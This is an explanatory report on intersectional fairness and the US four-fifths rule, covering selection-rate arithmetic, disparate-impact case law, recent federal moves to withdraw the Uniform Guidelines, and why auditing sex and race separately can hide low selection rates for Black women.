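# Intersectional Fairness and the Four-Fifths Rule

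## Protected attributes, combined groups and selection rates

Intersectional fairness concerns the treatment of people who belong to several protected groups at once, such as Black women or older workers with disabilities. Researchers examine whether hiring processes, lending decisions and software treat these people as well as everyone else, and how to measure this. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from US employment law, dating from 1978. Enforcement agencies compare the shares of applicants that an employer accepts from different groups and treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem. Intersectional fairness is relevant to the rule because an employer can pass the comparison for sex and for race separately and still reject Black women far more often than anyone else.

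Most of the examples come from hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners, which can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the main US law against job discrimination. When nobody can see why a program rejected someone, counts of who passed the screening and who did not may be the best evidence available.

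The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the word "intersectionality" in a 1989 essay on how discrimination law handles race and sex together, according to the reference entry *Intersectionality*.

### Groups and how they overlap

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. In US employment, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability. The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are federal guidelines on hiring tests and similar screens. The guidelines, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), exclude duties under the age and disability laws.

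The number of groups depends on which values each attribute can take, and for race those values are partly a matter of convention. Title VII does not define race, as the EEOC notes in its compliance manual, and the federal government's own statisticians call their racial categories "social-political constructs". The Uniform Guidelines call for employers to keep records on five racial and ethnic groups, with Pacific Islanders and Asians in the same group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's more recent *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists seven categories, separating Pacific Islanders from Asians and adding a category for people of two or more races. The rule implements a city law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year.

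A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one value of one attribute: all women, say, or all Black applicants. A combined group is everyone who shares values of two or more attributes, such as Black women. (Much of the literature says "intersectional group" for the same thing.)

Single-attribute groups overlap. A Black woman, for example, belongs to both the group of women and the group of Black applicants. Groups that combine the same attributes, such as sex and race, do not overlap, because any two of them differ in at least one attribute and the categories allow each person only one value per attribute. Every applicant therefore falls into exactly one combination.

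The New York rule includes a hypothetical audit that shows how groups based on a single attribute overlap, while combined groups count each person once. In the audit, a tool assesses 1,390 men and 1,181 women. Of the 797 white applicants, 412 are men, so adding the number of men to the number of white applicants counts those 412 people twice. The audit also lists 14 combined groups, one for each combination of two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories. Their sizes add up to 2,571, the total number of men and women.

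Each person belongs to exactly one combined group only if the categories don't overlap and the attributes stay the same throughout. People of mixed background go in the category for two or more races, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection puts all Hispanic applicants in one category whatever their race. The audit leaves out another 250 people because their sex or race is unknown. Groups defined by different attributes can overlap, as "Black women" and "women over forty" do.

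For M attributes with two values each, *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) counts 2M single-attribute groups and 2^M groups that combine all the attributes. The paper calls fairness across single-attribute groups "independent" group fairness, which is slightly misleading because these groups share members. One can also count every group that fixes some attributes and leaves the rest open. Each attribute then has three settings (its first value, its second value or "any"), which makes 3^M groups in all.

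| Two-valued attributes | Single-attribute groups | Groups combining all attributes | Groups fixing any selection of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 |

When sex and race each have two values, the nine groups in the last column are the four single-attribute groups, the four combined groups and the whole applicant pool.

Protected attributes often have more than two values, which makes the number of combinations grow even faster. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. Multiplying these gives 2,592 combined groups, even without including age.

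### Selection rates and the running example

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome:

selection rate = (applicants from the group who receive the outcome) / (all applicants from the group)

The outcome can be a job, an interview, a promotion or advancement to the next round. In the New York rule's example, 100 Hispanic women apply for a position and 40 get an interview after use of the software, so their selection rate is 40%.

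This report uses one invented example from here on. An employer receives 400 applications, 100 from each of four combined groups, and selects 50 white men, 48 white women, 48 Black men and 34 Black women.

| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 100 (50%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Black | 48 of 100 (48%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |
| White and Black | 98 of 200 (49%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

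The table's four inner cells show the selection rates for the combined groups. The totals along the edges show the rates for the single-attribute groups, which are 49% for men, 41% for women, 49% for white applicants and 41% for Black applicants. Each total combines two cells of equal size, so it is their average. The 41% rate for women, for instance, is halfway between 48% for white women and 34% for Black women, and none of the four combined groups has a selection rate of 41%.

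Equal group sizes are unrealistic, though they simplify the arithmetic. In New York's illustration, the combined groups range from 17 Native American or Alaska Native women to 412 white men.

To compare rates, auditors commonly use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (highest selection rate among the groups compared)

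The group with the highest selection rate always has an impact ratio of 1. In the New York illustration, the tool selects 667 of the 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of the 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979. A group's ratio depends on which groups it is compared with. The rule requires one set of ratios for sex, another for race and ethnicity, and a third for the combinations, and each set has its own highest rate. The first set compares women with men. The third compares Black women, whose rate is 45.7%, with white men, who have the highest rate of the 14 combined groups at 52.2%, so the ratio for Black women is 0.876.

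Some hiring software scores applicants without selecting any. For such tools, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. It gives the example of a program that rates applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. The method turns any score into a yes-or-no outcome, so an applicant just above the median counts the same as one at the top.

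Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source library for checking machine-learning models, describes two ways to compare the highest and lowest selection rates: as a ratio and as a difference. The choice matters much more when rates are low than when they are high. Suppose one employer accepts 50% of one group and 45% of another, while a second accepts 10% and 5%. Both have a gap of five percentage points, but the first has an impact ratio of 0.9 and the second has a ratio of 0.5, meaning that applicants from its worse-off group are half as likely to be accepted.

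### Statistical parity and equal error rates

Statistical parity is the condition that all groups have the same selection rate. In symbols, for every group g on the list,

P(selected | group g) = P(selected)

so that knowing an applicant's group tells an observer nothing about the applicant's chance of selection. Under exact parity every impact ratio is 1 and every difference is 0. The running example fails the condition on sex, on race and on the combinations. So would nearly any real set of hiring figures, if only by a fraction of a point, which is why regulators and researchers work with degrees of departure from parity. The condition has several names. Fairlearn uses "demographic parity" and lists "disparate impact" among the alternatives, an invitation to confusion, because disparate impact is a legal theory and equal selection rates are a fact of arithmetic.

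Statistical parity does not depend on who is qualified, but error-rate criteria do. One of them, equalized odds, requires selection rates to be equal across groups among qualified applicants, and also among unqualified applicants. Suppose half the men and a quarter of the women in a pool are qualified. An employer that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors and so satisfies equalized odds, but it fails statistical parity because it selects 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

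Calculating selection rates requires only a list of applicants and their outcomes, but checking error rates also requires a reliable record of who was qualified, including among the applicants the employer rejected.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as when a manager discards applications from women. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group, such as a minimum height that rules out more women than men. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact does not have to prove that the employer meant to exclude anyone. The EEOC refers to both kinds when it writes that Title VII prohibits discrimination "by motivation or impact".

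The Uniform Guidelines use the term "adverse impact", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2009) describes as "a substantially different rate of selection" that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, generally by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. For example, a typing test may produce a large gap in selection rates and still be lawful for hiring typists.

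Knappenberger (2026) describes how disparate impact cases have traditionally been argued in court in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The plaintiff shows a significant statistical disparity and ties it to a specific practice. The employer answers that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that would discriminate less.

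The figures in the running example could have resulted from either kind of discrimination or from neither. A recruiter who deliberately marked down Black women could have produced them. So could a screening program that never received anyone's race or sex but gave weight to a characteristic that happened to be rarer among Black women. Whether that was unlawful would depend on whether the characteristic mattered for the job. Software makes the second possibility more pressing, since a program has no motive for a court to examine. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, therefore addresses AI selection tools in terms of adverse impact.

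In June 2026, Knappenberger reports, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability based on effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. The office reads disparate-impact law as covering only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". That reading would bring disparate impact much closer to disparate treatment. It would also largely exclude unintended gaps between groups, the kind an opaque program is most likely to create.

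By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Supreme Court is to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could carry over to employment. The EEOC can withdraw its guidelines on its own authority, but the disparate-impact provisions that Burrows defends are part of the Civil Rights Act, and only Congress or the courts could remove them.

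## The four-fifths rule: calculation, legal role and limits

The four-fifths rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC proposes to withdraw, in a paragraph on how to judge selection rates. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination, it was unclear whether employers could keep using tests that white applicants passed more often than Black applicants, and federal agencies gave conflicting advice. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe how four agencies agreed on the guidelines in 1978. Validating a test was technical and expensive, and employers had to do it only if the test had an adverse impact, so the definition of adverse impact mattered a great deal.

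### The text and the calculation

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate that is below 80% of the highest group's "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact" (EEOC, 1978). A rate above 80% of the highest group's generally will not be.

In the running example, the employer selects 98 of 200 men (49%) and 82 of 200 women (41%). The impact ratio for women is 41/49, or 0.837, so the employer passes on sex. The rates are also 49% for White applicants and 41% for Black applicants, so it passes on race as well. Employers keep these records by sex and by race, and the usual calculation doesn't include a separate rate for Black women.

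With a top rate of 49%, the cut-off is 0.8 × 49%, or 39.2%. If the employer had selected 78 women instead of 82, a change of four decisions out of 400, the women's rate would have been 39% and their ratio 0.796, which fails the rule.

The rule applies to men as well as women. If the employer had selected 49% of women and 39% of men, the same arithmetic would have counted as evidence of adverse impact on men.

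The word "generally" allows for the exceptions in the rest of the paragraph. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", while a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. If every man and woman in the running example really had the same 45% chance of selection, a gap of eight points or more in either direction would still occur about 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. With ten times as many applicants (2,000 men and 2,000 women) and the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.837, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million times.

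Two more exceptions concern who applies. Suppose an employer selects 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.89. It then advertises widely to women, and 50 more apply, many of them with less experience. If it selects ten of them, it has selected 50 of 150 women, or 33%, and the ratio drops to 0.74 even though the employer has selected more women. The agencies may excuse a low ratio when special recruiting has changed the pool. Conversely, an employer known for its hostility to women may get applications only from the most determined and best-qualified women, and select them at a high rate. The agencies may find adverse impact there despite a good ratio.

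If the figures are too small to rely on, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer has kept no figures and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

### Counting selections or rejections

Suppose 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check. The impact ratio is 90/98, or 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But 2% of men and 10% of women fail the check, so women are five times as likely to be rejected because of it. If the pass rate for men stayed at 98%, the rate for women could fall to 78.4% before the employer risked breaching the rule. Women would then fail nearly eleven times as often as men.

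The table sets this example beside the running example and two pairs of rates from Raghavan and Kim.

| Selection rates of the two groups | Impact ratio | Rejection rates | Rejection rate of the worse-off group, as a multiple of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 90% | 0.92 | 2% and 10% | 5.0 |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 10% and 27% | 2.7 |
| 49% and 41% | 0.84 | 51% and 59% | 1.2 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 98% and 98.5% | 1.0 |

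Only the last row falls below four-fifths, and its two groups are rejected at almost the same rate. Raghavan and Kim doubt that this is the more serious case. Per 1,000 Black applicants, a gap between 2% and 1.5% means five fewer hires, while a gap between 90% and 73% means 170 fewer.

Boston police officers challenged a hair test for drugs in *Jones v. City of Boston*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2014. Over eight years, about 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of tests on white officers and cadets. Roughly 99% of each group passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. But Black officers were more than four times as likely to test positive, and the court held that they had shown enough of a disparity to make the city justify the test.

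Whether it is more informative to compare groups' selection rates or their rejection rates depends on the decision. Hiring rates are more informative for a job that few applicants get, while failure rates are more informative for a drug test that nearly everyone passes. The guidelines state the rule in terms of selection rates for both.

### The ratio in a disparate-impact case

Disparate-impact law predates the four-fifths rule. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees challenged an electricity company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion that opposes the way the EEOC has applied the case, recounts the facts. Neither requirement had a significant relation to doing the job well,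 and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

Congress wrote the disparate impact theory into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had made disparate impact cases harder for employees to win. An employer had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the employees then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling but kept the requirement that employees identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

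Once an employee has tied a disparity to a practice, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the employee can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, but Raghavan and Kim note that very few succeed this way.

The four-fifths ratio can help only with the first step, showing the disparity, which lawyers call the prima facie case. Even there, courts have treated it cautiously, as the rulings collected by Raghavan and Kim show. The Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and appeals courts, before and since, have called it a helpful benchmark, not particularly persuasive and not legally binding. A low ratio has not always been enough for a prima facie case, particularly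 when few people took the test.

Courts rely more on significance tests, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, than on the four-fifths rule. These tests give the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, which courts compare with a conventional cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%. Some judges also want the gap to be large enough to matter in practice, and may use the four-fifths ratio to assess this.

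Raghavan and Kim illustrate the need for a statistical test with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the adverse impact would have been on men instead. Raghavan and Kim rightly call the disparity at the larger firm "clearly more meaningful", but a claim based on it might still fail in court, because a chi-squared test on those figures gives a p-value just over 10%, above even the loosest cut-off. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same hiring rates, the p-value falls to about 2%.

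Hiring usually takes several stages, so adverse impact can be measured at each stage or across the whole process. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies will not usually examine the parts of a process that has no adverse impact overall. They make exceptions, for instance where courts have already found a requirement such as a minimum height or a clean arrest record to be unrelated to the job.

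The Supreme Court refused to treat that policy as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut considered candidates for promotion to supervisor only if they passed a written test. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, compared with nearly 80% of the 259 white candidates, for a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose among those who passed, and promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. The overall result favoured Black candidates, but the Court held, five to four, that Title VII protects individuals. The state therefore could not defend itself against claims from people the test had eliminated by pointing to others of the same race whom it had promoted.

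An employer that uses software as a first screen is therefore accountable for the software's selection rates, even if later interviews balance the final totals. The reasoning in *Teal* also seems to help a Black woman whose employer cites its record with white women and Black men in its defense, though the case concerned only race.

### Why the ratio does not decide the outcome

An employer that fails the four-fifths rule has not necessarily broken the law, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court held that to discard the results because of race, the city needed a "strong basis in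 evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The large gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city could have defended the exams as job-related, and nobody had shown that it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

Passing the rule is no defence either. The Boston officers made out their case even though the ratio was about 0.99. An employer that deliberately turned away some women because of their sex would be liable for disparate treatment even if its ratio stayed at 0.85. Raghavan and Kim point out that the guidelines explicitly exclude individual complaints from the rule. A passing ratio meant only that the agencies would probably not take action against the employer.

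### Error rates and the spread to software

Criticism of the rule began almost at once. In a 1979 article in *Management Science*, Irwin Greenberg treated it as a statistical test and analysed its error rates. He found that with small samples the rule often flags employers that treat groups alike and often clears employers that do not.

Chance can move the ratio of selection rates across the 0.8 threshold in either direction, especially when there are few applicants. If an employer tosses a fair coin for each of ten men and ten women and hires those who get heads, the ratio falls below 0.8, against one sex or the other, 56% of the time. With 100 of each, this happens about 11% of the time. If each man instead has a 50% chance of selection and each woman a 35% chance, the true ratio is 0.7. Women's selection rate still reaches four-fifths of men's about 42% of the time with ten of each, and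 about a fifth of the time with 100 of each.

Significance tests reduce the false alarms, but with enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. If an employer assesses 20,000 men and 20,000 women and selects 50% of the men and 49% of the women, the gap is significant at the 5% level, though few people would think an impact ratio of 0.98 justifies a lawsuit. Raghavan and Kim also note that tests of the difference between two rates need less data when the rates are close to 0 or 1, so the result depends on how selective the employer is, as it does under the four-fifths rule.

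Software developers later adopted the rule as a definition of fairness. In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues, computer scientists who wanted to detect and remove bias from data, defined disparate impact as a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 or less. In *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argued that computer scientists had taken one part of discrimination law out of context and mistaken it for the whole, and that popular fairness toolkits had spread the mistake by building it into code. These toolkits report a number labelled "disparate impact" that doesn't account for job-relatedness, alternatives or sample size, though a developer may reasonably assume that it settles a legal question.

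The objection is right about the law, but the label also hides a change in how people use the ratio. An agency calculates it after an employer has made its decisions, to decide whether to look more closely. Raghavan and Kim explain that a developer may calculate it beforehand and use it as a target, instructing a learning algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Commercial vendors often do something similar by hand. They build a model, compare selection rates, remove the data that contribute to any significant gap and rebuild until the model passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it can also be a way to prevent any plaintiff from getting past the first step of a case.

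Searching automatically for a model that passes the four-fifths rule can hide why selection rates differ. Industrial psychologists have long checked tests for adverse impact before using them, but they weigh the result against evidence of how well the test predicts performance and decide themselves whether to change it. An automatic search makes that trade-off by formula, so the developer may never learn which other models were available, or that the chosen one relies heavily on where applicants went to college.

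When a tool scores candidates, the ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Suppose a program scores 100 men and 100 women. With a cut-off of 60 points, 80 men and 70 women pass, a ratio of 0.88. With a cut-off of 80 points, 30 men and 15 women pass, a ratio of 0.5. A vendor could truthfully report the ratio at 60 points, and an employer that interviews from the top of the list down could still meet twice as many men as women. Some newer tools produce no score, only a written description of the candidate or a list of skills from a résumé, so there is no obvious selection rate to compare until somebody acts on the text.

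Still, much of this criticism concerns uses that the agencies never intended. They presented the rule as a "practical device" for finding "serious discrepancies", and they included provisos on significance and sample size. A ratio also measures how large the disparity is, which a significance test cannot do. Raghavan and Kim object to using a fixed threshold in place of judgment, but they accept comparisons of selection rates as one useful kind of evidence. They observe that courts consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance.

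### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has worked to limit the use of disparate impact, the legal theory behind the rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026), the order directed the government to reconsider investigations that rest on disparate-impact claims, and most of the resulting changes were at the Justice Department and the EEOC. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations on discrimination by recipients of federal money, reasoning that the relevant statute forbids only intentional discrimination.

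In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC had been applying them. On 9 June the office answered that they were not.

The office argues from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It writes that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some protected group, so an employer that faces liability for the impact alone will watch its racial totals and adjust its decisions to improve them. The office considers this racial discrimination, and argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers into doing so either. Its narrow reading of Title VII ties liability to probable intent in order to remove that pressure.

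Three limits follow from that reading. An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The employee must prove that the practice, not some outside factor, caused the disparity, and that an equally effective alternative exists, taking cost into account.

The office uses *Ricci* to show the bind employers are in. New Haven could keep the exam results and risk a suit from Black firefighters, or discard them and discriminate against white firefighters. But the city lost because it had no strong evidence that a disparate-impact suit would succeed. The office concedes this in a footnote and replies that the case shows how disparate-impact law pushes employers towards race-based decisions even when they would not have been liable. That is a fair point about incentives, but it could equally support clearer guidance on when employers are safe, which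 the guidelines were partly meant to provide.

The Court in *Ricci* expressly left the constitutional question open. The office relies most on passages from a separate concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that the Court had postponed the "evil day" of deciding whether disparate-impact law and equal protection could coexist. He also suggested that the law might survive as an "evidentiary tool" for exposing intentional discrimination, and the office now adopts that reading. For more recent support, it cites *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in much the same way.

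*Griggs* is harder to fit into this account. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, so they could be unlawful only if they had no plausible connection to the job. Duke Power required a general intelligence test and a high-school education. The office responds that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent, and held that this was no defense. The steps Congress enacted in 1991 do not require proof of intent either.

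In criticizing the guidelines themselves, the office focuses mostly on validation. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validity study, 25 for another and 19 for a third, and argues that a typical employer cannot understand them. Its opinion never discusses the four-fifths rule, which determines when an employer has to consider validation.

The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that a group including former EEOC chairs and general counsel published a detailed rebuttal of the opinion on 1 July, calling the opinion legally flawed and warning that it could mislead employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII, whatever the EEOC does with its guidelines. The employer's defence is also in the statute, so employers would keep it but lose an officially approved method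 of proving it.

The agencies have acted on the opinion regardless. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations while keeping the requirement that federal employers use job-related selection methods. The law firm NT Lakis dates the change to 31 July and expects it to have limited practical effect on private employers. The trade publication HR Dive reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan through 2029 calls for a crackdown on disparate-impact theories. The commission has also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting workforce figures by race and sex.

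The EEOC has split its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines into two parts. It put the interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule, on a fast track without public comment, and projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Withdrawing the record-keeping requirements requires a public comment period. Law360 reported that the proposed rescission was at the White House for review in October, and no final rule had been reported by early December. The EEOC says its action would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

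Judges could still consult the guidelines after a final rule. National Law Review notes that courts had long accepted the guidelines' validation methods, which draw on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent, as a way to prove business necessity. It advises employers to keep their validation records, since a court may still judge a hiring test by the old standards.

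## Why testing one attribute at a time can miss a disparity

The employer in the running example passes the four-fifths rule on sex and on race, with a ratio of 0.84 on each. But it selects 34% of Black women and 50% of white men, a ratio of 0.68. Neither single-attribute ratio shows this gap, because the rate for women averages white and Black women, and the rate for Black applicants averages men and women.

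### How averaging hides a low rate

The selection rate for women is a weighted average, where the weights are each combined group's share of the women who applied:

rate for women = (white share of women × rate for white women) + (Black share of women × rate for Black women)

In the running example, the two weights are equal. White women's higher selection rate raises the overall rate for women, and Black men's raises the overall rate for Black applicants. The employer could have selected as few as 31 of the 100 Black women and still passed on both race and sex, with a ratio of 0.81 on each. The ratio of Black women's rate to white men's would then have been 0.62.

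The smaller a combined group is, the less it affects the selection rates of the larger groups it belongs to. Suppose 1,000 people apply: 620 white men, 180 white women, 180 Black men and 20 Black women. Black women are a tenth of the women and a tenth of the Black applicants. If the employer selects no Black women and half of everyone else, the selection rate is 45% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.9. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is also 0.9.

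If every combined group's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the highest, the single-attribute groups must also pass, because each of their rates is a weighted average of the combined groups' rates. Checking the combinations would therefore make the separate checks redundant if there were no sampling error, but combined groups are smaller, so their rates are less reliable.

### Perfect parity on each attribute

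An employer can have an impact ratio of 1 for both sex and race and still select combined groups at very different rates. Suppose it has 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 20% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 20% of Black women. The selection rate is 40% for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants, but a Black woman is a third as likely to be selected as a white woman or a Black man.

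*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) gives a starker example, in which all white women and Black men pass and all Black women and white men fail. Michael Kearns and colleagues had earlier named this kind of pattern "fairness gerrymandering".

In both versions white men do as badly as Black women, which makes the example look contrived. When the four groups are the same size, exact parity on sex and race forces this result. When the sizes differ, only the numbers of people have to balance, and the rates can be far apart. Take the pool of 1,000 again, with these selections:

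| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 620 | 240 | 38.7% |
| White women | 180 | 80 | 44.4% |
| Black men | 180 | 80 | 44.4% |
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The employer selects 80 of 200 women and 320 of 800 men, which is 40% of each. It also selects 80 of 200 Black applicants and 320 of 800 white applicants. At a 40% rate, eight Black women would have been selected, but none were. White men are also eight short, but there are so many of them that this lowers their selection rate by only a little more than one percentage point. An audit that tested sex and race separately would find no disparity.

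### Additive disadvantage and interaction

A hidden disparity can arise even if an employer doesn't single out Black women. Suppose a screening process lowers the selection rate by eight percentage points for women and by another eight for Black applicants, starting from 50% for white men. White women and Black men are then selected at 42%, and Black women, who are subject to both reductions, at 34%. If the four groups are equal in size, women and Black applicants are each selected at 38%, compared with 46% for men and white applicants. Both single-attribute ratios are therefore 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.68, the same as in the running example.

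Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, a 2025 conference paper, separate this situation from one in which the attributes interact. Applied to selection rates, their measure of interaction is:

interaction = rate for Black women − rate for white women − rate for Black men + rate for white men

If the penalties simply add up, the result is zero. A negative result means Black women do worse than the two separate penalties would predict.

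| Example | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Ratio on sex and on race | Lowest combined ratio | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Running example | 50% | 48% | 48% | 34% | 0.84 | 0.68 | −12 points |
| Parity on each attribute | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.33 | −80 points |

Kanubala and Valera define four types of discrimination by whether each attribute has a gap and whether there is an interaction between them. Discrimination is "single-axis" if only one attribute has a gap and there is no interaction, and "multiple" if both have gaps and there is no interaction, as in the top row. It is "intersectional" if there is an interaction but neither attribute has a gap, as in the bottom row, and "compounded" if both attributes have gaps and there is an interaction. The running example is compounded because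 women and Black applicants are each eight points behind and there is an interaction.

The distinction affects the remedy. In the additive example, removing the penalty on women would raise Black women's selection rate to 42% and the lowest ratio to 0.84. The bottom row has no gap on either attribute, so there is no such penalty to remove.

Kanubala and Valera's definition of purely intersectional discrimination is very narrow, however. A penalty that fell only on Black women would also lower the averages for women and for Black applicants. If the rate were 34% for Black women and 50% for the other three groups, each attribute would show a gap of eight points, so the case would count as compounded under their definitions. They simulate intersectional bias in loan decisions by giving gender and race only a joint effect, which doesn't generally satisfy their own definition. A disadvantage specific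 to Black women, which is what most people mean by intersectional discrimination, usually shows up in the single-attribute figures, but the gap may be too small to fail a test.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In the additive example, white women's and Black men's rates are each 84% of white men's. If the penalties multiplied, Black women's rate would be 0.84 × 0.84 × 50%, or 35.3%. Their actual rate is 34%, so there is a small interaction when the rates are compared as ratios, as in the four-fifths rule, but none in percentage points.

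### When single-attribute results predict combined ones

Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, showed when the worst combined impact ratio can be calculated from the single-attribute ratios alone. They measure a gap as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, ignoring the sign. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, the largest combined gap is the sum of the largest gaps on each attribute. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios, the worst combined impact ratio is then the product of the worst ratios on each attribute.

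For selection rates, this requires sex and race to be independent both among applicants and among the people the employer selects, so that knowing someone's sex doesn't help predict their race. In the running example, multiplying gives 0.837 × 0.837, or 0.70, which is close to the true ratio of 0.68. In the example with parity on each attribute, multiplying gives 1, but the true ratio is 0.33. Sex and race are independent among the applicants in that example, because all four groups are the same size, but not among the people selected, where three-quarters of the women are white and three-quarters of the men are Black.

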